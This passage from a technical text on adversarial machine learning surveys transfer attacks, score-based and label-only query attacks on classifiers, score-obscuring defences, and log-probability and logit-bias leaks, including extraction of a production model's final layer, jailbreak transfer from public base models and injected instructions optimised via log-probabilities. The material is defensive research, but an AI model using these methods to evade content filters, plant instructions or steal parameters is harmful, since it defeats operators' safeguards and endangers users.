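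The researchers also trained a substitute on the target's answers to harmless prompts, which made the two models more alike and improved transfer. For language models at least, this supports the suggestion by Eykholt and colleagues that harmless queries could be enough to train a substitute. An operator who watches only for forbidden requests would miss this preparation.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain why some attacks work on one model but fail on another that behaves identically. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$, a list of $H$ numbers, and computes its output as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

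If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, both networks therefore make the same error. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal representation, the output of the first network changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and that of the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. These usually differ. When $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second is on average only about

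$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times as large, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction. With 4,096 numbers, that is little more than 1 per cent.

Outsiders cannot alter a hidden model's internal representation directly. But Gupta and colleagues argue that giving a picture to many chatbots has a similar effect, because an adapter feeds the image encoder's output into the language model, and each model's adapter does this differently. This would explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer jailbreaks hidden in pictures, even though text jailbreaks transferred between the same kinds of model. The attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues probably transfer better because they only have to make the encoder mistake one thing for another, not steer the language model into breaking its rules.

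*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that image classifiers hardened by adversarial training make better substitutes for crafting attacks than ordinary ones. Hardened classifiers rely on general, meaningful features of a picture that other models also use, so a perturbation that disturbs those features affects many models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports that attacks transfer better from hardened models to ordinary ones than the other way round. Publishing a hardened model may therefore make it easier to attack other people's secret models.

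### Public relatives of a hidden model

Most organisations start from a pretrained model that someone else has published and adjust it to their own task, a step called fine-tuning. They may keep the fine-tuned model secret, but anyone can download the original.

Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much a published model helps an attacker target a model fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned 352 image classifiers from 21 families of published models, treated each as the hidden target, and ran about 20,000 comparisons in which the attacker had different amounts of information about how the target was made. Their simplest attack used only the published original. It altered an image to make the original's representation of it as different as possible from that of the unaltered image, without using any information about what the target classified or how. This attack was more effective than a strong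 query-based method and often nearly as effective as one with full access to the target. Having the original's parameters was about as useful to the attacker as knowing everything else about how the target was made.

Language models show the same pattern. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks crafted on the pretrained model from which a target was fine-tuned worked significantly better than jailbreaks crafted on unrelated models. An attacker could even prepare jailbreaks for fine-tuned versions before their release. Gupta and colleagues found that versions of one Llama model stayed so similar that even attacks on internal representations transferred between them.

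If our marketplace built its weapons filter on a freely downloadable model, encrypting the finished file would therefore give little protection against a seller who can guess which model it was. The marketplace could keep its choice secret too, but there are only so many popular models for a seller to try. How much protection secrecy gives depends on how closely any public model resembles the hidden one, which the operator may be unable to control. Even a model trained from scratch can closely resemble a public one, as OpenAI's encoder seems to.

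The OWASP AI Exchange points out that the substitute can also be another company's closed model, if its rate limits and monitoring are less strict than the target's. The attacker still has to search by querying the substitute, but the target's operator cannot see those queries.

### Obscurity or a key

Security engineers distrust defences that depend on the attacker not knowing how a system works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has everything but the key. By this principle, a model should withstand adversarial inputs even if the attacker knows its parameters.

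A defender of secrecy can reply that every cipher also has a secret key, and that the parameters are the model's key. The operator can publish the model's design and training method, as Kerckhoffs would want, and keep only the parameters private.

A cryptographic key is random, so an attacker learns nothing about it by studying other keys, and a key that is almost right is normally useless. Model parameters, however, come from training on data and tasks that many models share, and an approximate copy of a model can be enough for an attack. In the experiment by Papernot and colleagues, a substitute that misread a third of all digits still produced images that fooled the target almost four times out of five. Each answer to a query also reveals information about the target's parameters, and in some cases attackers can use these answers to recover part of them.

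A greater difficulty is that stolen parameters are hard to replace. The owner of a stolen key can quickly generate a new one, which makes the old one worthless. A large model may take months and a great deal of money to retrain, and retraining may not help, because the stolen copy remains useful to an attacker unless the new model makes different errors. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, varying only the random starting point. Perturbations crafted on some of them worked about as well, or only slightly worse, on the others. Fine-tuning costs less than retraining, but the results on public relatives suggest that many weaknesses would survive it.

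The comparison with a key therefore fails. Secrecy can still help, since Kerckhoffs's principle is only a rule against relying on it, and an operator can also keep a sound system secret. Secrecy prevented most of the attacks on Claude Opus 4 that used only transfer, and it makes other attackers rely on queries, which the operator can limit and monitor. An operator who follows the principle would test the model as if the parameters had leaked, fix what can be fixed, and treat any further benefit of secrecy as temporary.

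### What secrecy costs

Users of a secret model cannot run it on their own computers. A hospital has to send its patients' scans to the operator or do without the model, and a ship or a remote clinic needs a network connection to use it. Users cannot examine why the model made a mistake or adapt it beyond what the operator permits, and a researcher may be unable to repeat an experiment once the operator has withdrawn the version it used. A secure enclave would let users run the model locally, but attackers could run it locally too.

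Secrecy also weakens outside audits. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send queries may miss serious faults. With the parameters, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures, study the model's internal workings, and fine-tune it to see whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. The researchers also want auditors to have information on the training data, methods and internal tests.

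Timm and colleagues searched for universal jailbreaks and found none for two of the models, but from outside they could not tell whether those models had no such jailbreak or had one that was hard to find.

Access to the parameters doesn't guarantee a better test, however. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, attacks using stock phrasings took less computing than attacks using gradients. Papernot and colleagues attacked a model with masked gradients and succeeded 10 per cent of the time using its parameters, but 39 per cent of the time using a substitute model. An auditor who relied on the parameters might have reported only the lower rate. Auditors with the parameters should therefore still run the attacks available to outsiders.

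The operator need not publish the parameters to allow such an audit. Casper and colleagues discuss safeguards such as letting auditors run their tests through a controlled interface, having them work on the operator's premises, and binding them by contract. The interface can return gradients while the parameters stay on the operator's machines. Secrecy is meant to keep those gradients from attackers, so the operator has to vet the auditors and guard their accounts. The public also has to rely on auditors chosen by the company they are auditing, unless a regulator or a court can insist on others.

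## Withholding or blurring a classifier's confidence scores

Even if an operator keeps a model's parameters secret, the model's answers may reveal much of their content. A confidence score changes with almost every change to the input, so an attacker can see at once whether the last change helped, whereas a label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary. The operator can withhold the scores, round them, add noise to them or make them deliberately misleading. A few years ago, this could increase the number of queries an attack needed from a few dozen to several thousand. Newer attacks that use only labels avoid most of that increase, at least when the attacker will accept any wrong label.

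### What a score reveals

Take again the toy classifier that judges a photograph by how metallic ($x_1$) and how colourful ($x_2$) the object looks. The seller can't see its weights but receives the weapon score $F$. If the seller changes feature $i$ by a small step $h$, up or down, Taylor's theorem gives

$$F(x\pm h e_i)=F(x)\pm h\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}+\frac{h^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}\pm\frac{h^3}{6}\,\frac{\partial^3 F}{\partial x_i^3}+\dots$$

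Subtracting the lower score from the upper one cancels $F(x)$ and the $h^2$ term. Dividing by $2h$ gives the estimate introduced earlier, along with its error:

$$\frac{F(x+he_i)-F(x-he_i)}{2h}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}+\frac{h^2}{6}\,\frac{\partial^3 F}{\partial x_i^3}+\dots$$

The error shrinks with the square of the step, so a small step gives an accurate slope. For the photograph at $(0.6,\,0.3)$ and a step of 0.01, the scores for "more metallic" and "less metallic" are 0.69847 and 0.68135, which gives a slope of 0.856. Two more queries give a slope of −0.428 for colour. Both slopes are correct to three decimals, so the seller has learned from four queries what they could have calculated from the parameters.

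The 301,056 queries calculated earlier for a real photograph would take three and a half days at one query a second, and an attack usually needs many such estimates.

Attackers save queries by changing all the values at once. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual formula:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

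Here $f$ is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, such as the lead of the top label over the runner-up, and $\mu$ is a small step. Each $u_i$ is a pattern of random numbers, one per colour value. The fraction measures how steeply $f$ rises along that pattern, and the sum weights each pattern by its slope. Over many patterns, the random parts cancel, leaving the gradient. With 100 patterns, the estimate takes 101 queries. It is still a poor approximation, but it aligns with the gradient about ten times as well as a random direction does, and the attacker only needs to make some progress at each step.

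Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar gradients, so the seller can also change blocks of 16 by 16 pixels together, which leaves only 588 values to estimate. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes an attack called Bandit that uses this similarity and the similarity between gradients at successive steps.

Random search does without a gradient. The best-known example comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. Their method tracks the margin

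$$L(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x),$$

the score of the correct label $y$ minus the highest score of any other label. The attack recolours a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on. Each attempt takes one query, and the attack uses only the direction in which the margin moved. To stop it, an operator has to hide which of two pictures is closer to fooling the model. Hiding the exact size of the difference isn't enough.

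### Searching with labels alone

Without scores, the attacker can't see whether a small change has helped, so label-only attacks measure a distance instead. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$ and a direction of change $d$, they look for

$$g(d)=\min\{\,r>0 : \text{the label of } x+r\,d \text{ differs from } y\,\},$$

the shortest distance at which the label changes. A shorter distance means a better direction, so $g$ can replace the missing score.

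The seller can find this distance by bisection. Suppose the photograph gets the label "pistol" at $r=0$ and "hair dryer" at $r=1$. The seller queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within $1/2^{10}=1/1024$, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale. In the toy classifier, making the object less metallic and more colourful at equal rates crosses the boundary at $r=0.1333$, and ten queries place it between 0.1328 and 0.1338. The seller needs all ten queries to get this one number from labels alone, but would get a useful number from every query if the classifier returned scores.

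Later attacks avoid most of the bisections by testing each new direction once, at the best distance found so far, and doing a full bisection only if the label has changed there. The RayS attack also tries a narrower set of directions. It moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, then reverses the changes in whole blocks at a time to see whether the distance shrinks.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improved the starting point by deriving the first direction from the mix of fine and coarse detail in the photograph itself, which takes no queries. On the ResNet-50 classifier, this direction crossed the boundary at an average distance of 0.078 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.518 for the starting direction of RayS. A common limit on the perturbation is 0.05, so the new attack starts close to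 its goal.

### How much the scores are still worth

The table compares score-based and label-only attacks on ResNet-50, with the same limit of 0.05 (12.75/255) and attackers who accept any wrong label. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the score-based attacks on 1,000 photographs, with up to 10,000 queries each. Liu and colleagues measured the label-only attacks on 200 photographs, with up to 5,000 queries each.

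| Attack | What the attacker sees | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | All scores | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| Bandit | All scores | 99.6% | 428 |
| SignHunter | All scores | 100% | 314 |
| Square Attack | All scores | 100% | 74 |
| RayS | Label only | 100% | 522 |
| ADBA | Label only | 100% | 249 |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | Label only | 100% | 180 |

The two studies used different photographs, so small differences between their results mean little. But withholding the scores now seems to multiply the best attacker's queries by only about 2.4. RayS (2020) needs fewer queries without scores than NES (2018) needs with them, so better search methods made up for the loss of the scores within two years. Most photographs are also easier to attack than the average of 180 queries suggests, since half of them took 39 or fewer.

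The number of flagged queries may rise even less. A score-based search that starts from the pistol stays on the forbidden side until it succeeds, so the marketplace flags nearly all 74 queries. If the label-only search is flagged at the same rate as RayS was in Debenedetti and colleagues' counts, the marketplace flags about three quarters of its 180 queries, or roughly 134. At seven violations per account, the seller would need 20 accounts instead of 11.

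Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services using only the top label. They succeeded on every test photograph with Google's Cloud Vision, after an average of 19 queries, and their lowest success rate was 75 per cent, with Tencent's service. These figures probably overstate the danger to a weapons filter, because a service with tens of thousands of labels has many near-synonyms, and a small change to the image can easily change which label ranks first.

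Withholding scores protects much better against targeted attacks, which seek a particular wrong label, than against attacks that accept any error. The 20 per cent success rate that Suya and colleagues gave for label-only attacks with 10,000 queries came from targeted attacks, which is why it differs so much from the figures in the table. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most directions eventually lead to some error, so an attacker who accepts any wrong label can start from almost any of them, whereas one who wants "teapot" learns nothing until the model answers "teapot". On ImageNet photographs, only 0.5 per cent of the directions that Yuan and colleagues derived from an unrelated picture reached the chosen label, compared with 10 per cent of those derived from a picture that already had that label. On a collection with only ten labels, the figures were 21 and 39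 per cent, so the protection grows with the number of labels.

The operator of a face-recognition door lock would therefore benefit more from withholding scores than the marketplace would, because an intruder has to pass as one particular employee.

### Returning fewer scores or rounder ones

Returning only the top few scores gives no protection against an attacker who accepts any wrong label, because the Square Attack can calculate its margin from the top two.

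If the service returns only the top label and its score, the attacker cannot see the second-ranked class or its score. The known attacks for this setting do worse than a label-only attack, which suggests a lack of research rather than safety. SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the attacker's chosen label on top throughout, performed best in Suya and colleagues' comparison of targeted attacks.

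Rounding removes small differences between scores. In the toy example, with scores rounded to two decimals and a step of 0.01, the scores for "more metallic" and "less metallic" become 0.70 and 0.68, which gives a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.856. For colour, both scores become 0.69, so the slope seems to be zero. But the seller can take a larger step of 0.1, and the rounded scores then give slopes of 0.85 for metallic and −0.40 for colour, close to the true ones.

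Rounding hides more when each input value has less effect on the score. In the larger example from the last section, with 150,528 weights of 0.001 or −0.001 and a score of 0.91, moving one colour value across its whole range changes the score by less than 0.0001. If the score is rounded to two decimals, an attacker who changes one value at a time sees no difference. Changing many values together, as random search does, can still change the rounded score. Random search will waste queries on ties, where the rounded score stays the same, but it gets a usable answer whenever a change is large enough. Coarser rounding produces more ties, and the coarsest leaves only the label.

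### Noise

An operator can also add random noise, so that two similar pictures get scores in an unreliable order. The attacker's usual reply is to send the same picture several times and average the answers. If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $k$ answers has

$$\sigma_k=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

Cutting the noise to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many queries, but the attacker can choose how much noise to remove.

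Dashtbani and colleagues tested noise as a defence against the Square Attack on small images. With light noise added to the input, the attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time when it sent each picture once, and 83 per cent when it sent each picture ten times and averaged the answers. With averaging, successful attacks took a mean of about 1,800 queries instead of 48.

Noise can also change the predicted label. In one set of tests on ResNet-50, the heavier input noise reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.1 percentage points, and output noise reduced it by 2.2. A defence proposed in the same work avoids this by multiplying all the model's raw outputs, called logits, by one random positive number before turning them into scores. This keeps the labels in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. The defence reduced the success rate of the Square Attack on ResNet-50 from 100 per cent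 to 60 per cent when the multiplier varied between 0.5 and 10, and to 49 per cent when it varied between 0.5 and 1,000.

The toy classifier shows why the wider range works. The seller's photograph has $z=0.8$ and a true score of 0.69. Multiplying $z$ by 0.5 gives a score of 0.60, and multiplying it by 10 gives 0.9997. If the multiplier can be anything up to 1,000, about 99 per cent of answers will show a score above 0.999, whatever the true confidence, so the operator is in practice withholding the true scores and showing a number close to 1 instead.

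### Deliberately misleading scores

Noise makes the attacker's measurements unreliable, whereas a misleading score steers the search the wrong way. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, divide the margin between the top two logits into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverse its direction within each interval. The simplest version replaces the true margin $L$ with

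$$D(L)=2\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau}\right\rfloor\tau+\tau-L ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau=6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. A seller who has improved the picture from 5 to 4 sees the margin rise and throws the improvement away. The label never changes, because a positive margin stays positive.

On a classifier of small images, the Square Attack reduced accuracy from 95 to 0.1 per cent within 2,500 queries. With the misleading scores, accuracy stayed at 81 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for an adversarially trained model. But an attacker who knows about the reversal can look for changes that raise the displayed margin. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, accuracy fell from 81 to 57 per cent. They therefore designed a second version, in which the displayed margin rises and falls in a wave. In their tests,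 this version resisted attackers who searched in the opposite direction or in both directions.

It did less well against attackers who switch direction whenever they get stuck. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, their success rate against the wave version rose from 46 to 81 per cent, though the average number of queries also rose, from 115 to 2,946. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found the same weakness and proposed a replacement in *Dashed Line Defense*.

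Their defence cuts each interval into narrow strips. In every other strip, the displayed margin falls when the true one falls, and in the strips between, it rises. The two kinds of strip also show very different values. With the settings Fu and colleagues used, a true margin of 4 appears as 0.6 and a true margin of 3 appears as 3.9. A seller who has reached 4 is stuck, because every better picture shows a number above 0.6 until one fools the model. The seller can also get stuck when searching for higher numbers, because they can't tell which kind of strip a picture falls in.

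Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 photographs that their RegNet-Y classifier labelled correctly, allowing the attacker up to 2,500 queries per photograph. The table gives the share that the classifier still labelled correctly after the ordinary Square Attack and after the most damaging of four versions of that attack, including the one that switches direction.

| Defence | After the ordinary attack | After the most damaging version |
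|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Noise added to the input | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Misleading scores, simple version | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| Misleading scores, wave version | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

The simple version looked like the best of the four defences until attackers adapted to it, and then it was the worst. The row for noise makes that defence look stronger than it is, because none of the four versions of the attack averages the model's answers to repeated queries. The version that did most damage to the Dashed Line Defense sometimes accepts a change that seems to set the attack back. Against an undefended model, that tactic left 61.5 per cent of the photographs correctly labelled instead of 3.1 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place can therefore do much worse by choosing the wrong version.

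Javeri and colleagues published a more elaborate method in October 2026. For each query, it computes a set of scores whose apparent gradient points away from the true one. In their tests, the stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30 per cent of photographs against this method, 36 per cent against random multipliers and 41 per cent against the wave version. They did not test the Dashed Line Defense. Their method also alters the scores more than the others do, moving an average of 29 percentage points of probability between labels, about twice as much as the wave version. It altered every answer in their sample at least slightly.

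All of these defences keep the label intact, so none affects an attacker who ignores the scores. Chen and colleagues considered this acceptable because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues still gave that reason in 2026. Liu and colleagues' attack undermines that reason, because it succeeded on 97.5 per cent of photographs within 1,000 queries on ResNet-50. Misleading scores can protect no better than withholding scores altogether. The 66.3 per cent in the table is therefore the most the defence can preserve, and a good label-only attack would probably leave much less. An operator might still prefer misleading scores to none if users find them useful, which depends on how far they are from the true scores.

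### Why a missing signal is not robustness

Gradient masking hides a model's errors without removing them. The simplest case is rounding a weapon score to 0 or 1. The rounded score has zero slope everywhere except at the boundary, where the score jumps. The toy photograph at $(0.4,\,0.5)$ still passes the filter, as it did before the rounding, but an attacker who calculates a gradient gets a list of zeros and might conclude that no small change affects the result.

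The same holds for every defence that changes only the scores. The adversarial inputs within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of a photograph $x$ with label $y$ form the set

$$\{\,x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon,\ \text{the label of } x' \text{ differs from } y\,\}.$$

This definition depends on the classifier's labels and not on its scores, so a defence that leaves every label unchanged leaves every adversarial input misclassified. Papers on misleading scores describe the lack of any drop in accuracy as an advantage, but keeping every label the same also means that the defence can't correct any errors.

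Masking has often misled testers. Andriushchenko and colleagues call it "often the reason why seemingly robust models turn out to be non-robust", and they designed the Square Attack partly to get round it. The attack uses random search, which doesn't need a local gradient but does rely on the model's real scores, so misleading scores can defeat it too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't improve worst-case robustness, and that it would raise a model's result on a standard robustness test "in an undesirable manner". To avoid this, testers should remove any layer that alters the scores and attack the model underneath.

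Removing a classifier's errors has a different effect from hiding its scores. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack succeeded on 48.5 per cent of photographs within 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, about half its success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50. The attacker had no scores in either case, so hiding them can't explain the difference.

Masking confidence scores still has some value as a security measure, because an attacker who has to send 180 queries instead of 74 gives the operator more chances to notice the attack. But the failure of an attack that depends on scores is not evidence that the model has no adversarial inputs.

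### Scores in the email headers

An operator also has to know where the scores go. Proofpoint's email filter, mentioned earlier, exposed them in message headers, which let researchers train a substitute model. The filter had no public query interface, but anyone who could send an email through it and read the headers could query it. The flaw is on the public list of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case.

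The toy classifier shows how much a substitute can learn from scores. Since $F=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the seller can recover $z$ from any score:

$$z=\ln\frac{F}{1-F}.$$

For an object that is neither metallic nor colourful, the score is 0.269, so $z=-1$, which is the constant in the formula. For a fully metallic object with no colour, the score is 0.953, so $z=3$ and the weight for metal is 4. For a colourful object with no metal, the score is 0.047, so $z=-3$ and the weight for colour is −2. The seller now has all the parameters from three queries. Rounding the scores to two decimals would have made little difference, because the seller would have calculated 3.94, −1.95 and −0.99 instead of 4, −2 and −1. If the seller had seen only the labels, they would have been "permitted", "blocked" and "permitted", which fit countless other weights.

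Recovering a classifier of this form with 5,000 word features would take 5,001 suitable emails. Neural networks cannot be solved this simply, but an attacker can still use their scores to train a substitute model on how far each example lies from the boundary, rather than only on which side it falls.

Email administrators can use such scores, for example, to set their own rules for borderline messages, but the filter could have written them to a log that only administrators could read. An operator who withholds scores from the main answer should also check for them in headers, error messages, debugging pages and old versions of the interface.

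### What users lose

Scores are most useful when they are calibrated, which means that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be right 80 per cent of the time. With calibrated scores, users can set their own threshold. If missing a weapon costs a marketplace $a$ and wrongly blocking a harmless listing costs $b$, it should block a listing whenever the expected cost of letting it through is higher:

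$$F\cdot a>(1-F)\cdot b, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad F>\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

A marketplace for school supplies might consider missing a weapon nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a listing, and so block every listing that scores above 0.1. A dealer in antique arms might set the threshold at 0.9. If the classifier returns only labels, both have to use the threshold its operator chose.

Users also lose a way to decide what to check first. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 pictures a day and its staff can look at 200. With scores, they can pick the 200 with the lowest confidence. With labels alone, they have to pick at random or check only blocked listings, and checking only those would never reveal the weapons that the model missed.

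Users can also take low confidence as a warning that an input is unlike anything the model has learned. Dashtbani and colleagues note that the gap between the top two scores is typically smaller for such inputs. If the system returns only a label, the user sees "hair dryer" whether the model's confidence was very high or close to chance.

Altered scores can be worse than none, because users may act on them. With random multipliers between 0.5 and 10, a photograph with a true score of 0.69 can receive any score from 0.60 to 0.9997, and uploading the same file again can return a different score. On small images, the multipliers raised the average calibration error from 2.7 to about 4 percentage points.

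Chen and colleagues report that their misleading scores reduced the calibration error, from 3.5 to 2.5 points on one classifier. They adjust the other logits so that the top score comes close to its proper value while the margin stays misleading. This requires more than two labels, because with only two the margin determines the confidence. In that case, the simple version of the defence reports a true margin of 5 (99 per cent confidence) as 1 (73 per cent) and a true margin of 1 as 5, so the more doubtful case looks nearly certain.

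Suppose that a model estimates from a photograph of a mole how likely it is to be melanoma, but reports only the more likely label. It would report "benign" both for a patient at 8 per cent and for one at 0.1 per cent. If a missed melanoma is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is justified above about 2 per cent, so the first patient should have one. The operator could lower the threshold for the "melanoma" label to 2 per cent, but a doctor would then be unable to tell a patient at 3 per cent from one at 90 per cent, who should be seen first.

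Reporting the score in broad bands, such as "below 2 per cent", "2 to 20 per cent" and "above 20 per cent", is a compromise. The bands preserve the distinctions the doctor acts on, but every edge between them gives an attacker another boundary to search for. Someone altering a picture to turn a 90 per cent result into "below 2 per cent" would see when the picture had reached the middle band.

The OWASP AI Exchange exempts medical decision support from its advice to obscure confidence, while Liu and colleagues mention medical imaging among the fields where systems already suppress it, for reasons such as privacy rules. Noisy or misleading scores seem unsuitable here, since a doctor decides about one patient at a time and a score that is right only on average doesn't help. It makes more sense to show accurate scores to identified clinicians and withhold them from everyone else, including users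 of any public app built on the same model. An attacker who takes over a clinician's account will still see the scores.

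## Log-probabilities and stated confidence in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is zero when a token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. OpenAI and Google used to return log-probabilities on request, but both have withdrawn them from many of their newer models.

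### How a log-probability guides a search

Suppose the marketplace has a language model read the text of each listing and answer with one of three tokens: "block", "allow" or "review". The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ln p_i=z_i-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The seller submits a listing, then changes one word and submits it again.

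| Token | First logit | First probability | First log-probability | Second logit | Second probability | Second log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| block | 2 | 84.4% | −0.170 | 1.6 | 77.4% | −0.257 |
| allow | 0 | 11.4% | −2.170 | 0 | 15.6% | −1.857 |
| review | −1 | 4.2% | −3.170 | −0.8 | 7.0% | −2.657 |

The most likely answer is "block" both before and after the seller changes a word, but the log-probability of "allow" has risen by 0.31, so the seller keeps the new word. Words can't be changed by small amounts like the colours in a photograph, which rules out the simplest gradient estimates, but random search still works.

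Without log-probabilities, the seller would have to count answers. If the model picks its token at random according to the probabilities, the seller would need about 530 answers to each wording to tell 11.4 per cent from 15.6 per cent with reasonable confidence. If the model always picks the most likely token, counting answers would not reveal this difference.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much log-probabilities help an attacker who plants instructions in a document. The planted instructions succeeded against GPT-4o 23.2 per cent of the time before any search and 76.8 per cent after a search guided by log-probabilities. Against GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 32.1 to 85.7 per cent.

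### How two settings revealed a layer

Logit bias is a setting that lets a user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the model samples the next token. A large negative number bans a token, while the model will almost always choose one with a large positive bias. Developers use the setting to restrict a model to certain answers or to imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

Logit bias and log-probabilities together revealed far more than providers had intended. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but a user could use logit bias to push any token into the top five, then correct for the known bias. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gave all the logits, except for an unknown constant added equally to each. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the final layer of two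 OpenAI models, for $4 (ada) and $12 (babbage).

Linear algebra explains why the logits reveal the layer:

1. Before its final layer, the model condenses the text $x$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(x)$. The length $h$ is the model's hidden dimension, usually a few thousand.
2. The final layer multiplies this list by a fixed matrix $W$ with one row per token, so the logits are $z=W\,g(x)$. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens.
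3. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W$. Although each list has about 100,000 entries, all of them lie in a space of only $h$ dimensions.
4. Once an outsider has collected $h$ independent lists, every further list is a combination of those. The number of independent lists gives $h$, and the lists span the same space as the columns of $W$.

The marketplace's model has a hidden dimension of 1. Its matrix is the single column (2, 0, −1), and the hidden number is 1 for the first wording and 0.8 for the second. The gap between "block" and "allow" is therefore always twice the gap between "allow" and "review". Log-probabilities have the same gaps as the logits, so the seller can use them to work out the column, except for its scale and a constant added to every entry. A column of (4, 0, −2) with hidden numbers half as large would give identical answers.

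For a real model, an outsider recovers $W$ only up to multiplication by an unknown $h\times h$ matrix. Gupta and colleagues used the same ambiguity to explain why some attacks on internal representations fail to transfer. The recovery method found the hidden dimension to within about two on five of six open models. The exception was the small version of GPT-2, which nominally has 768 dimensions. The method reported 757, and Carlini and colleagues showed that the model effectively uses only that many.

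OpenAI had approved the tests, and it confirmed that the dimensions were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Finding the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 or $800, depending on the version. The researchers didn't publish that dimension, at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered a similar method and estimated a dimension of about 4,096 for the same model family in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

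Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the extracted final layer, which is a small part of a model. An attacker who wants gradients for an adversarial input also needs the other layers, and the researchers knew of no obvious way to extend the method to them. Their result mattered more because it showed that ordinary queries could extract exact parameters from a commercial language model.

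The researchers notified the providers in December 2023. According to their web account, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of log-probabilities and logit bias together in one query. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

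The change made the attack more expensive without preventing it. With both settings, Carlini and colleagues needed a quarter of a query per logit. With logit bias and only the chosen token, their best method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many. At that ratio, extracting babbage's final layer would have cost around $180 instead of $12. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, but it would also have prevented legitimate uses. As a compromise, they suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens.

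### What rounding reveals

Log-probabilities also reveal how precisely a provider's computers store numbers. Adding 0.057 to each log-probability in the second listing (−0.257, −1.857 and −2.657) gives −0.2, −1.8 and −2.6. All three are whole tenths because the toy model stores its logits to one decimal place. If it stored more decimal places, such a match would be unlikely.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues applied this idea to real number formats in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026). With 20 log-probabilities from a single response, they could distinguish 32-bit, 8-bit and two 16-bit formats. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. Knowing the format doesn't help anyone fool the model, but competitors can learn something from it about how the provider saves computing, and customers could use it to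 detect a switch to lower-precision arithmetic.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) shows that logit bias can leak information even when a service returns no log-probabilities. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875, so in exact arithmetic an outsider could not tell the two pairs apart. But computers round, and the gap between the numbers they can store doubles at each power of two. A suitable bias lifts the first pair to 32, where rounding is coarser, and leaves the second just below 32. The model then picks a different token for each pair.

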